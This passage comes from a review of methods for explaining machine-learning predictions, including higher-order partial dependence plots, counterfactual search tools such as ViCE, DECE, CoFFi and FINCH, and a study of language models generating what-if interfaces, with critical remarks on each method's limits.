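A third-order partial dependence with 20 grid values per attribute is a cube of 8,000 numbers. W4SP averages the cube along one side to get a heatmap of 400 numbers, or along two sides to get a strip of 20. Angelini and colleagues call this a projection. They also calculate the standard deviation of the numbers that go into each average, since an average represents those numbers well only if they are close together.

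Projecting the joint table of the small example onto x gives an average of −1 at x = −1, with a standard deviation of 0, and an average of 1 at x = 1, with a standard deviation of 2. These averages equal the first-order partial dependence because the cases are spread evenly over the grid. In real data the two usually differ, since a projection weights every grid value equally, however few cases have it. If three-quarters of the cases had y = −1, the first-order partial dependence at x = 1 would be 0, while the projection would still be 1.

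The description of step 5 proposes comparing the projection with the first-order curve to see where they diverge. The two are identical in the small example, so this comparison would not reveal the interaction. The mean absolute error does reveal it, because it averages the sizes of the differences, so positive and negative differences cannot cancel.

To measure how much a projection loses, Angelini and colleagues used a model that predicts diabetes from eight attributes and computed its partial dependence on every pair and every set of three. The model's partial dependences can range from 0 to 1.

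| Projection | Number of projections | Values before | Values after | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes to one | 56 | 400 | 20 | 0.128 |
| Three attributes to two | 168 | 8,000 | 400 | 0.131 |
| Three attributes to one | 168 | 8,000 | 20 | 0.197 |

The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is 0.5, so 0.197 is considerable. Angelini and colleagues argue that it does no harm where the projected value is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, because the predicted class is then clear. But the class is not always clear in those ranges. If 4 of 20 values were 0.59 and the other 16 were 0.10, the average and the standard deviation would both be about 0.2, yet the model would predict diabetes for most patients in a fifth of the combinations. Angelini and colleagues apply this reasoning only to models with two classes and leave open how to judge a projection for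 models that predict a number.

### The diabetes case study

In the case study, an imaginary analyst applies the framework to the same diabetes model. The analyst first ranks the attributes by how much their first-order curves vary, using the importance measure of Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy. Pregnancies and blood pressure rank highest, and age ranks lowest.

The trend groups show that the flat curve for age hides three different trends, which together cover 37.2% of the cases. For pregnancies, only one group has a varying curve, so the average is a good description. For blood pressure, two groups depart from the average, but they contain less than 7% of the cases.

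Next, the analyst computes the 13 pairs that include pregnancies or blood pressure. These two attributes influence each other more than any third attribute influences either of them, and glucose and insulin have the next most influence. The analyst therefore computes two sets of three attributes, one adding glucose to pregnancies and blood pressure and the other adding insulin. Glucose matters mostly along one diagonal of the heatmap for pregnancies and blood pressure. Insulin matters over a wider area, but much of that area contains few or no patients.

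The analyst ends up with the curve for pregnancies, the heatmap for pregnancies and blood pressure, and the third-order result with insulin for a small part of that heatmap. The case study also considers a fourth-order partial dependence for less than 10% of the heatmap. This would involve fewer than 40 cells, each with 400 combinations of glucose and insulin, or under 16,000 combinations. Computing the full third-order partial dependence for two sets of three attributes takes 16,000, so the fourth-order computation would have been feasible.

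Skipping 54 of the 56 sets of three attributes accounted for nearly all of the reduction in computing time, from 32 minutes to 2. Whether this was wise depends on what the skipped sets contain. Angelini and colleagues could have checked, because they had computed all of them for the projection experiment, but the case study includes no such check. The analyst also didn't follow up the warning about age, leaving uncomputed five of the seven pairs and all of the sets of three that include it.

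Angelini and colleagues suggest that clinicians could learn something new from such an analysis, for example when the risk of diabetes decreases. In this model, the predicted risk falls as blood pressure rises, which is the opposite of what a doctor would expect, so a clinician should check the model and its data before drawing any medical conclusion.

### A study with 11 researchers

To evaluate the framework, Angelini and colleagues invited 11 researchers in machine learning and explainable AI to two group sessions, each lasting about two and three-quarter hours. All but one rated themselves as at least knowledgeable about machine learning, but seven had little or no knowledge of data visualization.

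In the first part, the participants spent about an hour analysing the diabetes data with ordinary plots. They had to name the two attributes with the most influence on the predictions. From the first-order plots, seven named both and four named one. After seeing the second-order plots, four fully confirmed their conclusions, five confirmed some of them, and two reached significantly different ones. Seven found the first task easy, but only one found the second easy, and six called it difficult or very difficult. More than half complained of a mental load that made them lose confidence in their choices.

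This is the more convincing part of the study, because the participants had to work out the answers themselves. It suggests that even people who know machine learning can struggle with a full set of heatmaps. Changing a conclusion was not necessarily a mistake, though, since four participants had an incomplete answer to correct.

In the second part, the organisers presented the new workflow in 14 stages, some of them repeats of earlier steps. After each stage, they asked participants whether it would have helped with the analysis and whether it was effective. For every stage, at least nine participants said it would have helped at least partially. Ten considered step 4, judging the accuracy of a plot, fully effective. Only five said the same of step 1, and many pointed out that later steps could change the ranking. At the end, nine fully agreed that the workflow gave better support than the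 ordinary plots, and two partially agreed.

By then, the organisers had already explained the correct answer, so they no longer measured correctness. The participants watched a simulated analysis with W4SP, using material prepared in advance, instead of doing the analysis themselves, so the nine favourable votes are opinions about a demonstration. More than half of the participants had also just found the ordinary plots mentally taxing, which may have made any alternative look better. The participants thought aloud in a group, so they could influence one another. Agreement was strongest on the claim that the workflow makes the computation manageable, although nobody had to wait for a calculation during the demonstration.

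The study does not show whether people would find the right attributes more often or more quickly with W4SP. Angelini and colleagues call for more quantitative comparisons with the classic approach.

### An effect that appears only at the third order

Working upwards from simple plots is risky if a strong effect leaves no trace in them. Suppose that a model has eight attributes but uses only three, x, y and z, and predicts 1 when xyz is positive and 0 otherwise. Each of the three is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. An analyst following the framework would see the following:

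- The first-order partial dependence of x, y and z is 0.5 throughout, so the ranking puts them level with the five attributes that the model ignores.
- In the trend groups, half of the cases are increasing and half are decreasing for each of the three. For the other five attributes, every curve is constant.
- All 28 heatmaps are 0.5 throughout, so the error between the first and second orders is zero everywhere.

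The trend groups provide a strong hint, because only x, y and z have curves that rise for some cases and fall for others. But the heatmaps suggest the opposite. Under the rule in step 4, a second-order plot confirms a first-order one if the two agree, so the analyst would accept three flat strips as accurate. An analyst who discarded the lowest-ranked attributes in step 1 might not even see the trend groups.

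If the analyst did compute the set x, y and z, the projection onto x would still be 0.5, but with a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum. W4SP can therefore expose such an effect once someone selects the right three attributes, but only the trend groups would suggest which three. In the case study, age gave a similar but weaker hint, and the analyst did not pursue it. Participants in the user study also considered sorting into subgroups the least helpful step. Angelini and colleagues suggest this was because the attribute with the most obvious subgroups was not among the most influential. But the ranking is based on the average curves, so an attribute with opposing trends will tend to rank low.

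Real models will seldom contain anything as extreme as xyz, but they can have partial versions of the problem. *Function Trees* gives an example with a known formula in which two attributes interact only weakly on average but take part in a substantial interaction with a third. Plotting the pair's interaction separately at three values of the third attribute shows the effect. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the two attributes act independently.

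For models built from decision trees, an analyst can look for such effects directly. The interaction values that Wettenstein and colleagues calculate add and subtract partial dependences of every order. For three attributes, the formula is

interaction value = PD(x, y, z) − PD(x, y) − PD(x, z) − PD(y, z) + PD(x) + PD(y) + PD(z) − average prediction

If the model's output is xyz, every term after the first is zero, so the interaction value is −1 or 1 for every case. A list of attribute sets sorted by the size of this value would have the set of x, y and z at the top, even if the simpler plots were flat. W4SP has no such list. For models other than trees, the straightforward calculation has to cover every subset of the attributes.

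### One axis for a group of attributes

The combined features effect plot starts from a group of attributes that belong together, such as everything a smartphone records about the use of apps. In the final version of the method, from 2022, Au and colleagues construct the plot as follows:

1. Find a weighted sum of the attributes in the group that is closely related to the outcome. A penalty reduces many of the weights to zero, which keeps the formula short.
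2. Take one case, and copy its values for the attributes that still have a weight into every row of the data.
3. Run the model on all the rows and average the predictions.
4. Draw a point, with the weighted sum for the case on the horizontal axis and the average prediction on the vertical axis.
5. Do the same for every other case.

In their illustration, three attributes have weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first case has the values 1, −1 and 2. Its weighted sum is 0.3 − 0.6 + 1.0 = 0.7. They then copy the three values into all six rows of the table, and the model predicts 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The first point is therefore at 0.7 across and 0.5 up.

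The height of the point is an ordinary third-order partial dependence, calculated at a real case's values for the three attributes in the group. The method therefore never combines values within the group that don't occur together, even when the attributes are strongly correlated. It can still produce impossible cases by combining the group's values with those of other attributes.

The number of predictions is the square of the number of cases, however many attributes are in the group. With 1,000 cases, that is a million predictions. A full grid with 20 values for each of three attributes would require 8 million.

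### Choosing the weights

An earlier method, totalvis, by Seedorff and Brown, also combines many attributes into one axis. It sets the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most among the cases, without using the outcome. It then moves every case to each of a series of points along this axis, converts the result back into attribute values and averages the predictions at each point. The output is a curve, but the axis is hard to interpret because most attributes have some weight. The conversion can also produce meaningless values, such as fractional counts.

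Au and colleagues' 2021 claim that the combined features effect plot takes less computation than totalvis is doubtful for large tables. They based it partly on the plot not converting anything back. But with 1,000 cases, the plot needs 1 million predictions, while totalvis needs 20,000 for each curve with 20 points on the axis.

The advantage of using the outcome to choose the weights is clearer in a simulation by Au and colleagues. They generated 500 cases with 50 attributes, and the outcome depended on a weighted sum of only five of them. They repeated this 100 times, training a random forest each time. When their method used the outcome, the average trend was close to the true one. When it ignored the outcome, it gave weight to attributes that correlated with one another, whether or not they affected the outcome, and the average trend was roughly flat.

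With totalvis, almost half the curves fell although the true trend rose, which Au and colleagues call misleading. Part of this may be an artefact, because principal component analysis does not determine which end of an axis is positive. Reversing all the weights turns a rising curve into a falling one with the same meaning.

They also applied the method to smartphone data with 1,821 attributes, using a random forest to predict how conscientious people consider themselves. App use was the most important group. Only four attributes have non-zero weights on its first axis, all of them measuring how many weather apps a person uses, and the predictions rise along that axis. Au and colleagues suggest that conscientious people like to prepare for bad weather. But the effect is too small to tell us much about any one person, because the average prediction rises only from about −0.09 to −0.06, while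 the typical error of the best models is about 0.7.

### What a single axis hides

The weather-app axis is easy to understand because its four attributes measure nearly the same thing. If an axis were a weighted sum of blood pressure, insulin and number of pregnancies, an analyst could not tell from its value what kind of patient it describes. Au and colleagues accept that a grouping makes sense only when some underlying factor describes it. Their method therefore suits groups of overlapping measurements better than the sets of distinct attributes that W4SP is intended for.

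A single axis also doesn't show which attribute is responsible for an effect. With weights of 0.3 and 0.6, raising the first attribute by 2 moves a case as far to the right as raising the second by 1, though the model may respond differently to the two changes. Cases with the same weighted sum can therefore have different average predictions, so the plot is a cloud of points rather than a curve. An analyst who sees a wide cloud can tell that the weighted sum leaves something out, but can't tell from the plot what it is.

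The method can also miss effects that exist only in combination. For the model xyz, no weighted sum of x, y and z is related to the outcome by the measure that Au and colleagues use, so the first step has no basis for choosing weights. An analyst who already suspected that these three attributes interact could give them equal weights by hand. The points would then alternate between −1 and 1 as the sum rose from −3 to −1, 1 and 3, which would make the effect obvious.

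## Changing several attributes of one case, 2020 to 2026

An applicant turned down by a bank wants to know what would change the prediction in their case, which an average over many cases cannot show. Since 2020, several tools have let analysts change multiple values in a single case at once.

Case A of the small example, where x and y are both −1, shows why single changes are not enough. The formula x + y + xy equals (1 + x)(1 + y) − 1, and both brackets are zero here. Changing one attribute to any value therefore leaves the prediction at −1, while changing both to 1 raises it to 3. If predictions above zero again count as positive, and x and y can each take any value between −1 and 1, about 40% of the combinations are positive. A tool that suggests single changes, as Prospector does, finds none of them from case A.

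### Searching for a counterfactual: ViCE and DECE

The What-If Tool's nearest counterfactual is always a real case from the data. Two tools from 2020 instead construct a counterfactual by altering the selected case until the prediction flips.

Gomez, Holter and colleagues (2020), in *ViCE*, extend the word-removal search behind Rivelo to numerical attributes. ViCE divides the range of each attribute into ten bins and then searches in steps:

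1. Move each attribute up one bin and down one bin, separately, and run the model on each altered copy of the case.
2. Keep the one move that takes the prediction furthest towards the other class.
3. Repeat from the altered case until the predicted class changes.

The search stops if it would have to change more than five attributes or move any attribute by more than five bins. With eight attributes, each step takes at most 16 predictions, so 25 steps take at most 400.

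Case A is a difficult starting point for this search. Suppose the bins for x and y are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. No first move changes the prediction, so all the moves tie. If the program stops when nothing improves, it finds no counterfactual. If it accepts a tied move, such as raising x to −0.5, then raising y begins to help, and after five moves the search reaches x = 0.5 and y = 0, where the prediction is 0.5. Gomez and colleagues do not say how ViCE breaks ties. If the table had other attributes that the model ignores, the search could also waste moves on them.

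ViCE draws each attribute as a column, with shading for the distribution of the data and one arrow for each bin the value has to move. The analyst can lock any attribute the person cannot change, and ViCE searches again without it. In the case study, the model predicts whether homeowners will keep up payments on a line of credit, and gives one applicant a 29% chance of a good outcome. ViCE suggests three changes together: many more satisfactory accounts, a longer time since the last late payment, and slightly more credit inquiries in the past six months. The last suggestion is odd, since lenders usually treat recent inquiries as a sign of risk. After the analyst locks the attributes that depend on time, ViCE finds no counterfactual within its limits.

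In another example, the model wrongly predicts diabetes for a patient, and ViCE shows that slightly higher blood pressure and thicker skin would change the prediction to healthy. This result is useful to someone checking the model, but it would be bad advice for the patient, because what changes the prediction may have little to do with the patient's actual health. Gomez and colleagues did not run a user study.

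Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, let all the attributes move at once. DECE looks for a set of counterfactuals that minimises

L = L_valid + λ₁ × L_dist + λ₂ × L_div

The first term is a penalty for counterfactuals that have not yet crossed into the other class. It falls to zero at the boundary, so it does not push counterfactuals much past it. The second term adds up the distances from the original case, and the third rewards counterfactuals that differ from one another. The two λs set the balance between the terms. DECE follows the slope of L downhill in small steps, then keeps only the few attributes that changed most in each counterfactual and repeats the search with the others held at their original values. Finally, it rounds values such as the number of pregnancies, and adjusts the result if rounding has undone the change of class.

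In DECE, the distance for a numerical attribute is the size of the change divided by the attribute's range and by 1 plus its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. Changing a category always adds 1 to the distance, which is at least as much as moving a number across its whole range. DECE therefore tends to avoid changing categories, whereas the What-If Tool adds almost nothing to the distance for swapping one police officer for another.

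A search that follows the slope also fails if it starts exactly at case A, because the prediction is flat there in both directions. It would find the slope if it started from random points nearby. If the analyst allows only one attribute to change, case A has no counterfactual.

The analyst can set that limit, choose how many counterfactuals to generate, and lock attributes or restrict their ranges. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model predicts that a master's programme will reject an imaginary student. More than half of the 15 counterfactuals require a score above 320 on the GRE or above 108 on the TOEFL, two admission tests. The student locks the university's rating and the grade average, caps both test scores, and searches again. One remaining option is to raise the GRE score from 310 to 317 and the TOEFL score from 96 to 100, and to get a stronger recommendation letter.

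### DECE's tests on subgroups

DECE can also test a rule about a subgroup by searching for exceptions to it. In another scenario, a medical student suspects that a neural network predicts no diabetes for anyone under 40 with a glucose level below 100. The model predicts that all 167 such patients in the data are healthy. But DECE finds altered versions of these patients, still within both limits, that the model classifies as diabetic. The student adds limits on body mass index, family history, pregnancies and blood pressure until the search finds no more exceptions, which leaves 86 patients.

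Some of the exceptions had a blood pressure of 0, which probably stood for a missing measurement. A search that can choose any value will use such flaws in the data, and the student had to exclude this value by hand. Cheng and colleagues take the absence of further exceptions as support for the rule, even for patients outside the data. It is some support, but a search can also miss exceptions because it got stuck, as it might at case A.

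For subgroups, DECE goes back to examining one attribute at a time, letting it take any value while the others stay within the subgroup's limits. Cheng and colleagues had first tried unrestricted counterfactuals, but found that so many interacting attributes would overwhelm users.

The restricted version can still reveal differences in treatment that the predictions alone do not. A network trained on 1,000 German credit records rated all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women in a well-off subgroup as good risks. In the counterfactuals, the prediction turned bad for the men only when the loan exceeded 10,000 marks, but for some of the women it did so at less than 6,000.

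Cheng and colleagues interviewed three medical students, who had a 30-minute introduction and then 20 minutes with DECE. Two found it easy to use, and one misread part of the display. Two doubted that patients should use it alone but said they would use it to help patients. The interviews did not test whether anyone drew correct conclusions. DECE is fast, taking about 16 seconds to find one counterfactual for each of 10,459 credit applicants, but it works only with two-class models whose slope it can calculate, which excludes random forests.

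### Slices that show where the prediction flips

A counterfactual is a single point on the far side of the decision boundary, which is where the predicted class changes in the space of attribute values. A tool called CoFFi draws a stretch of the boundary instead. Jan-Tobias Sohns, Christoph Garth and Heike Leitte first published CoFFi in 2023, and Sohns (2026) describes it in *Interactive Exploration of Model Predictions for Multivariate Data*.

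The simplest slice would vary two attributes and hold the rest at the case's own values, which gives a heatmap for one case. With eight attributes there are 28 such heatmaps, and none changes three attributes. CoFFi draws one map in which all the attributes can change together:

1. Put all the attributes on a common scale, and find the cases most similar to the selected one. Half of them must have the same predicted class and half a different one. The default is 100 cases.
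2. Use principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these neighbours vary most. Each direction is a weighted sum of attributes.
3. Lay a flat plane along the two directions, and shift it so that the selected case is at the centre.
4. Convert every pixel on the plane back into attribute values, run the model on them, and colour the pixel by the predicted class. Colours fade to white near the boundary.

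The pixel at position (a, b) represents the selected case plus a × w₁ + b × w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two directions.

The map's directions follow how the neighbouring real cases vary, so attributes that rise together in the data also rise together on the map. Including neighbours from another class tilts the plane towards a boundary, but a boundary may still not appear. Lines on the map show which way each attribute increases, and clicking a point shows all its values.

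With only two attributes, the plane contains every combination of their values. The map for case A would show a negative region around the case and a curved boundary that passes through x = 0, y = 0. An analyst would see that moving diagonally from the case reaches the boundary, while moving along either axis never does.

With more attributes, the analyst can fix any that cannot change or that matter little, and CoFFi recalculates the plane from the others. To help the analyst choose, it shows how much each attribute contributes to the plane next to how much the model relies on it for the neighbouring cases. If the two do not match, the plane mostly varies attributes that the model ignores. Fixing all but two attributes gives the ordinary heatmap for one case.

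Sohns demonstrates the tool on a woman who has diabetes, though a random forest predicts that she does not. Raising her body mass index by 1 would flip the prediction, and a counterfactual search might well return that change. The map shows that the new point lies in a tiny patch where the model predicts diabetes, surrounded by a large area where it does not. The patch is probably an accident of the training data, and raising her body mass index somewhat further would flip the prediction back. The main region where the model predicts diabetes begins at a glucose level of about 155 or a body mass index of about 47.

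After fixing five of the eight attributes, Sohns finds another small patch where all three remaining values differ from the woman's own. Each change alone lowers the predicted risk of diabetes, but together they flip the prediction to diabetic. Testing changes one at a time is therefore more misleading here than in case A, where single changes only appear useless.

Sohns compared CoFFi with two earlier methods, iLAMP and iNN, which flatten the whole data set onto a curved surface. The table gives the average distance, in standardised units, from a case to the nearest counterfactual visible on its map (lower is better). In the last column, CoFFi used only attributes of above-average importance, which makes the task easier.

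| Data | iLAMP | iNN | CoFFi | CoFFi, important attributes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 12.41 | 12.30 | 11.92 | 5.58 |
| Diabetes | 7.56 | 7.18 | 5.07 | 3.84 |
| Robot sensors | 22.60 | 22.33 | 14.97 | 5.61 |
| Space shuttle | 9.96 | 9.90 | 7.57 | 3.46 |

CoFFi does best on all four, but the large drop in the last column implies that a full-size map often misses much closer boundaries. Sohns also checked whether cases that look close to a boundary on the map are close according to a separate search. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.47. A wide safe area on the map is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is secure, since a boundary may lie just off the plane.

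A map of 300 by 300 pixels requires 90,000 predictions, which took less than 0.3 seconds with the models Sohns tried. But the maps became difficult to interpret beyond about ten attributes. Sohns also expects the tilted axes to put newcomers off, though no user study has tested this.

### FINCH and subsets of real cases

*FINCH* presents a tool that never alters a case. Its designers, Anna Kleinau, Bernhard Preim and Monique Meuschke, introduce the problem of interactions between attributes with the formula x + y + xy, from a 2021 review of the subject. A tool that scores each attribute separately has no obvious way to show the interaction term, xy.

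The analyst selects a case and an attribute for the horizontal axis. FINCH averages the model's predictions for the real cases at each value of that attribute and draws the result as a grey curve. Each time the analyst adds an attribute, FINCH keeps only the cases that resemble the selected one in all the attributes added so far, and draws a new curve from them. It keeps the most similar 5% of cases, or at least 50, and any others that are almost identical on those attributes, so that a category such as "weekend" keeps all its members.

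In the tool's running example, the grey curve for bicycle rentals peaks during the morning and evening rush hours. The selected case is from a weekend, and adding that attribute replaces the two peaks with one in the afternoon. Adding winter lowers the curve further, mostly in the morning. The chart shows only the grey curve and the two latest ones, so it stays readable however many attributes the analyst adds.

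For case A, with x on the axis, the grey curve rises from −1 to 1. Adding y leaves only cases A and C, both with a prediction of −1, so the new curve is flat. This example has only four cases, so it ignores the minimum of 50. The analyst can see that x matters in general but not when y is −1. To discover the joint change, the analyst still has to set y to 1 and watch the curve steepen.

An optional view separates the effect of the added attribute from its interaction with the earlier ones. The predictions for A and C average 1 less than the overall mean, so y alone should shift the grey curve down by 1, to −2 and 0. The actual values are both −1, and the differences, 1 and −1, are the interaction.

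Using only real cases rules out impossible combinations and lets FINCH draw the actual outcomes next to the predictions. But Friedman rejected this kind of average in 2001, because cases with different values of one attribute also differ in others. Strong correlation also leaves almost no data for most of the curve. If x and y are nearly equal in every case, for example, the cases with y near 3 all have x near 3. To reach the minimum of 50, FINCH then includes cases that are not very similar. It shows the distribution of the subset below the curve so that the analyst can notice this.

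The designers tried the tool on three more data sets:

- On the Titanic, a neural network gave 30-year-old women a better chance of survival than passengers in general, especially in first class. The actual outcomes showed that it still underestimated their chances.
- In Californian housing districts, predicted house values rose with income. For districts with about 2,000 people and 1,000 rooms, they were much lower and levelled off instead of rising steadily with income. Two people to a room suggests crowding, which neither number reveals alone.
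- In a health survey of 8,000 people, exercise went with a lower predicted risk of diabetes, more so for women. Among people who also had high blood pressure, this advantage disappeared.

The last result compares groups of people, so it does not show that exercise would fail to help someone with high blood pressure.

Five machine-learning experts tested FINCH by following a tutorial with the bicycle data and then answering questions about the diabetes survey on their own. All five quickly understood the subset for one added attribute, but some needed help with further ones. They all struggled with the view that separates interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. FINCH received a high average score of 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The designers report ratings and comments but not how many answers were right. One of the five experts had also helped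 set the tool's requirements. All five kept changing the case's values to see what would happen, although FINCH offers little help with choosing which values to change.

### Setting several values, or a goal

Other tools leave the changes to the user. SystemD, which Gathani, Hulsebos and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Decision Making via Interactive What-If Analysis*, built at the software company Sigma Computing, is for managers who want to raise a figure such as sales. The user can increase several attributes by chosen amounts or percentages, for every row or for one, and the program runs the model again. Each row moves from its own value, whereas partial dependence would set all the rows to the same one. (A percentage increase leaves a zero at zero.)

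The user can also state a goal, such as the highest possible sales, and set lower and upper limits for each attribute. SystemD then uses Bayesian optimisation, which tries a combination of changes, uses the results so far to estimate which combination is most promising, and tries that next. Because it tests whole combinations, it may still find an improvement when the prediction is flat at first, as in case A.

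In the main example, a random forest predicts which prospective customers will buy. Increasing the number of marketing emails each customer opens by 40% raises the predicted share of buyers by 1.35 percentage points, to 43.24%. When the user asks for the best result with an increase in opened emails of between 40% and 80%, SystemD reports 90.54%. Most of that gain presumably comes from changes to other attributes, since the example mentions no limits on them. The percentages match 31 buyers out of 74 before any change, 32 after the first and 67 after the second. The first change may therefore have altered the prediction for only one customer, and 74 customers would be very few to support a forecast of such a large gain. Gathani and colleagues warn that an optimal solution can perform badly after a small change to the data or the model.

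The researchers demonstrated SystemD to five of the company's employees in sessions of about 45 minutes. All five saw strong value in using it at work, but most needed help to understand the results. The researchers operated the program while participants suggested what to try, so the sessions measured the participants' interest more than their skill at using it.

Feature Space Navigator again uses sliders and single cases. Isacco Beretta and colleagues first presented the tool in 2023, and Beretta includes it in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026). Counterfactual searches need a formula for how hard each change is, and most apply the same one to everybody. Beretta argues that this can't be right, because changing jobs, for example, is easier in some towns than in others, and the data may not record that. The user should therefore decide which changes are acceptable.

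The program colours each slider by the model's score, much as Prospector colours its bars, and recalculates all the colours after every move. Case A is as hard to solve here as in Prospector, because the user has to move one slider before the other shows the effect of changing both attributes.

In Beretta's example, a random forest rates a loan applicant as a bad risk. The user reduces the loan amount, which improves the score slightly, and then changes the length of the loan, which changes the rating to good. A user who always follows the best colour is carrying out ViCE's search by hand, with larger steps. Beretta ran no user study, and acknowledges that the tool accepts unrealistic combinations and becomes tiring to use with many attributes. Moving one slider also doesn't move the others, even when a real change, such as a new job, would also affect salary. Accounting for such effects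 requires a causal model, as in causal dependence plots.

### What-if interfaces from ordinary language

In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), Gathani, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a language model could build the whole interface from a question. They assembled 405 questions about five business data sets. A typical question is what would happen to customer losses if customers with one product had two and complaints fell by half.

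They first asked three language models to write the program directly, giving each model 150 questions. GPT-5 failed to produce a working interface for 20.7% of its questions, GPT-4o for 44.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 17.3%. Depending on the model, 35.5% to 81.9% of the working interfaces got at least one part of the question wrong. The worst model for goals got the goal wrong in 77.5% of the cases that had one, and the worst model for constraints got them wrong in 58.2%.

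Errors that let the code run are more dangerous than those that stop it. One question was how far two kinds of advertising had to rise together to push sales above $950,000, counting only weeks with little activity of a third kind. GPT-5 produced a complete interface with sliders and a heatmap, which reported that the target was out of reach and that sales could reach at most $933,027. Nothing on the screen revealed that the code had mistakenly trained the prediction model on all weeks and tested only increases too small to make much difference.

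Gathani and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. The language model first fills in a short specification that names the goal, the changes, the constraints and the rows to include. A fixed program then turns the specification into an interface, so the same specification always gives the same result. For the advertising question, this version found a combination with predicted sales of $1,253,612.

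The first step is still unreliable. Of 1,215 specifications, 52.4% were correct. Most of the rest, 520 out of 578, produced a working interface that did not match the user's question. For example, one user asked to increase a score by 0.5, and the interface set it to 0.5 instead. When a person identified the type of error and a language model repaired it, the share of correct specifications rose to 80.4%. Some repairs introduced new errors.

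Both figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers had already corrected mistakes about the type of question before the models wrote the specifications, and the repairs depended on someone recognising the error. Language models correctly judged whether a specification contained an error only 64% of the time. The study included no ordinary users, so it is unknown whether they could do better. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

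When a question concerns only some of the rows, the program trains a new prediction model on those rows. The answer then describes the new model rather than the existing one the user wanted to examine.

### How far a joint change holds

Someone who learns that two changes together would flip a prediction may make them only approximately. The counterfactual that ViCE might reach for case A, x = 0.5 and y = 0, fails if either value falls one bin short. Such small margins are typical because ViCE and DECE both stop soon after crossing the decision boundary. CoFFi shows how far the values can move on one plane before the prediction changes, and DECE's subgroups test whether a rule holds for many cases. In SystemD and Feature Space Navigator, users have to try nearby values themselves.

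The tools also differ in whether the order of the changes matters and in what keeps the altered case realistic.

| Tool | Does order matter? | What keeps the case realistic |
|---|---|---|
| ViCE | Yes, each step depends on the last | Locks, and limits on the number and size of changes |
| DECE | No, attributes change together | Locks and ranges that the analyst sets |
| CoFFi | No, attributes change together | Correlations among similar cases |
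| FINCH | For the steps, but not the final curve | It uses only real cases |
| SystemD | No, the user enters all changes together | Ranges that the user sets |
| Feature Space Navigator | For the colours, but not the final score | The user's judgement |

A model's prediction depends only on the final values, so the order in which an analyst considers attributes can affect only what a search finds or how a tool explains the result. In FINCH, it affects the explanation by changing which attribute appears responsible. The average prediction in the small example is 0. If the analyst describes case A by x first, the average for similar cases falls to −1, and adding y changes nothing. If the analyst starts with y instead, the average falls to −1 at that step, and adding x changes nothing.
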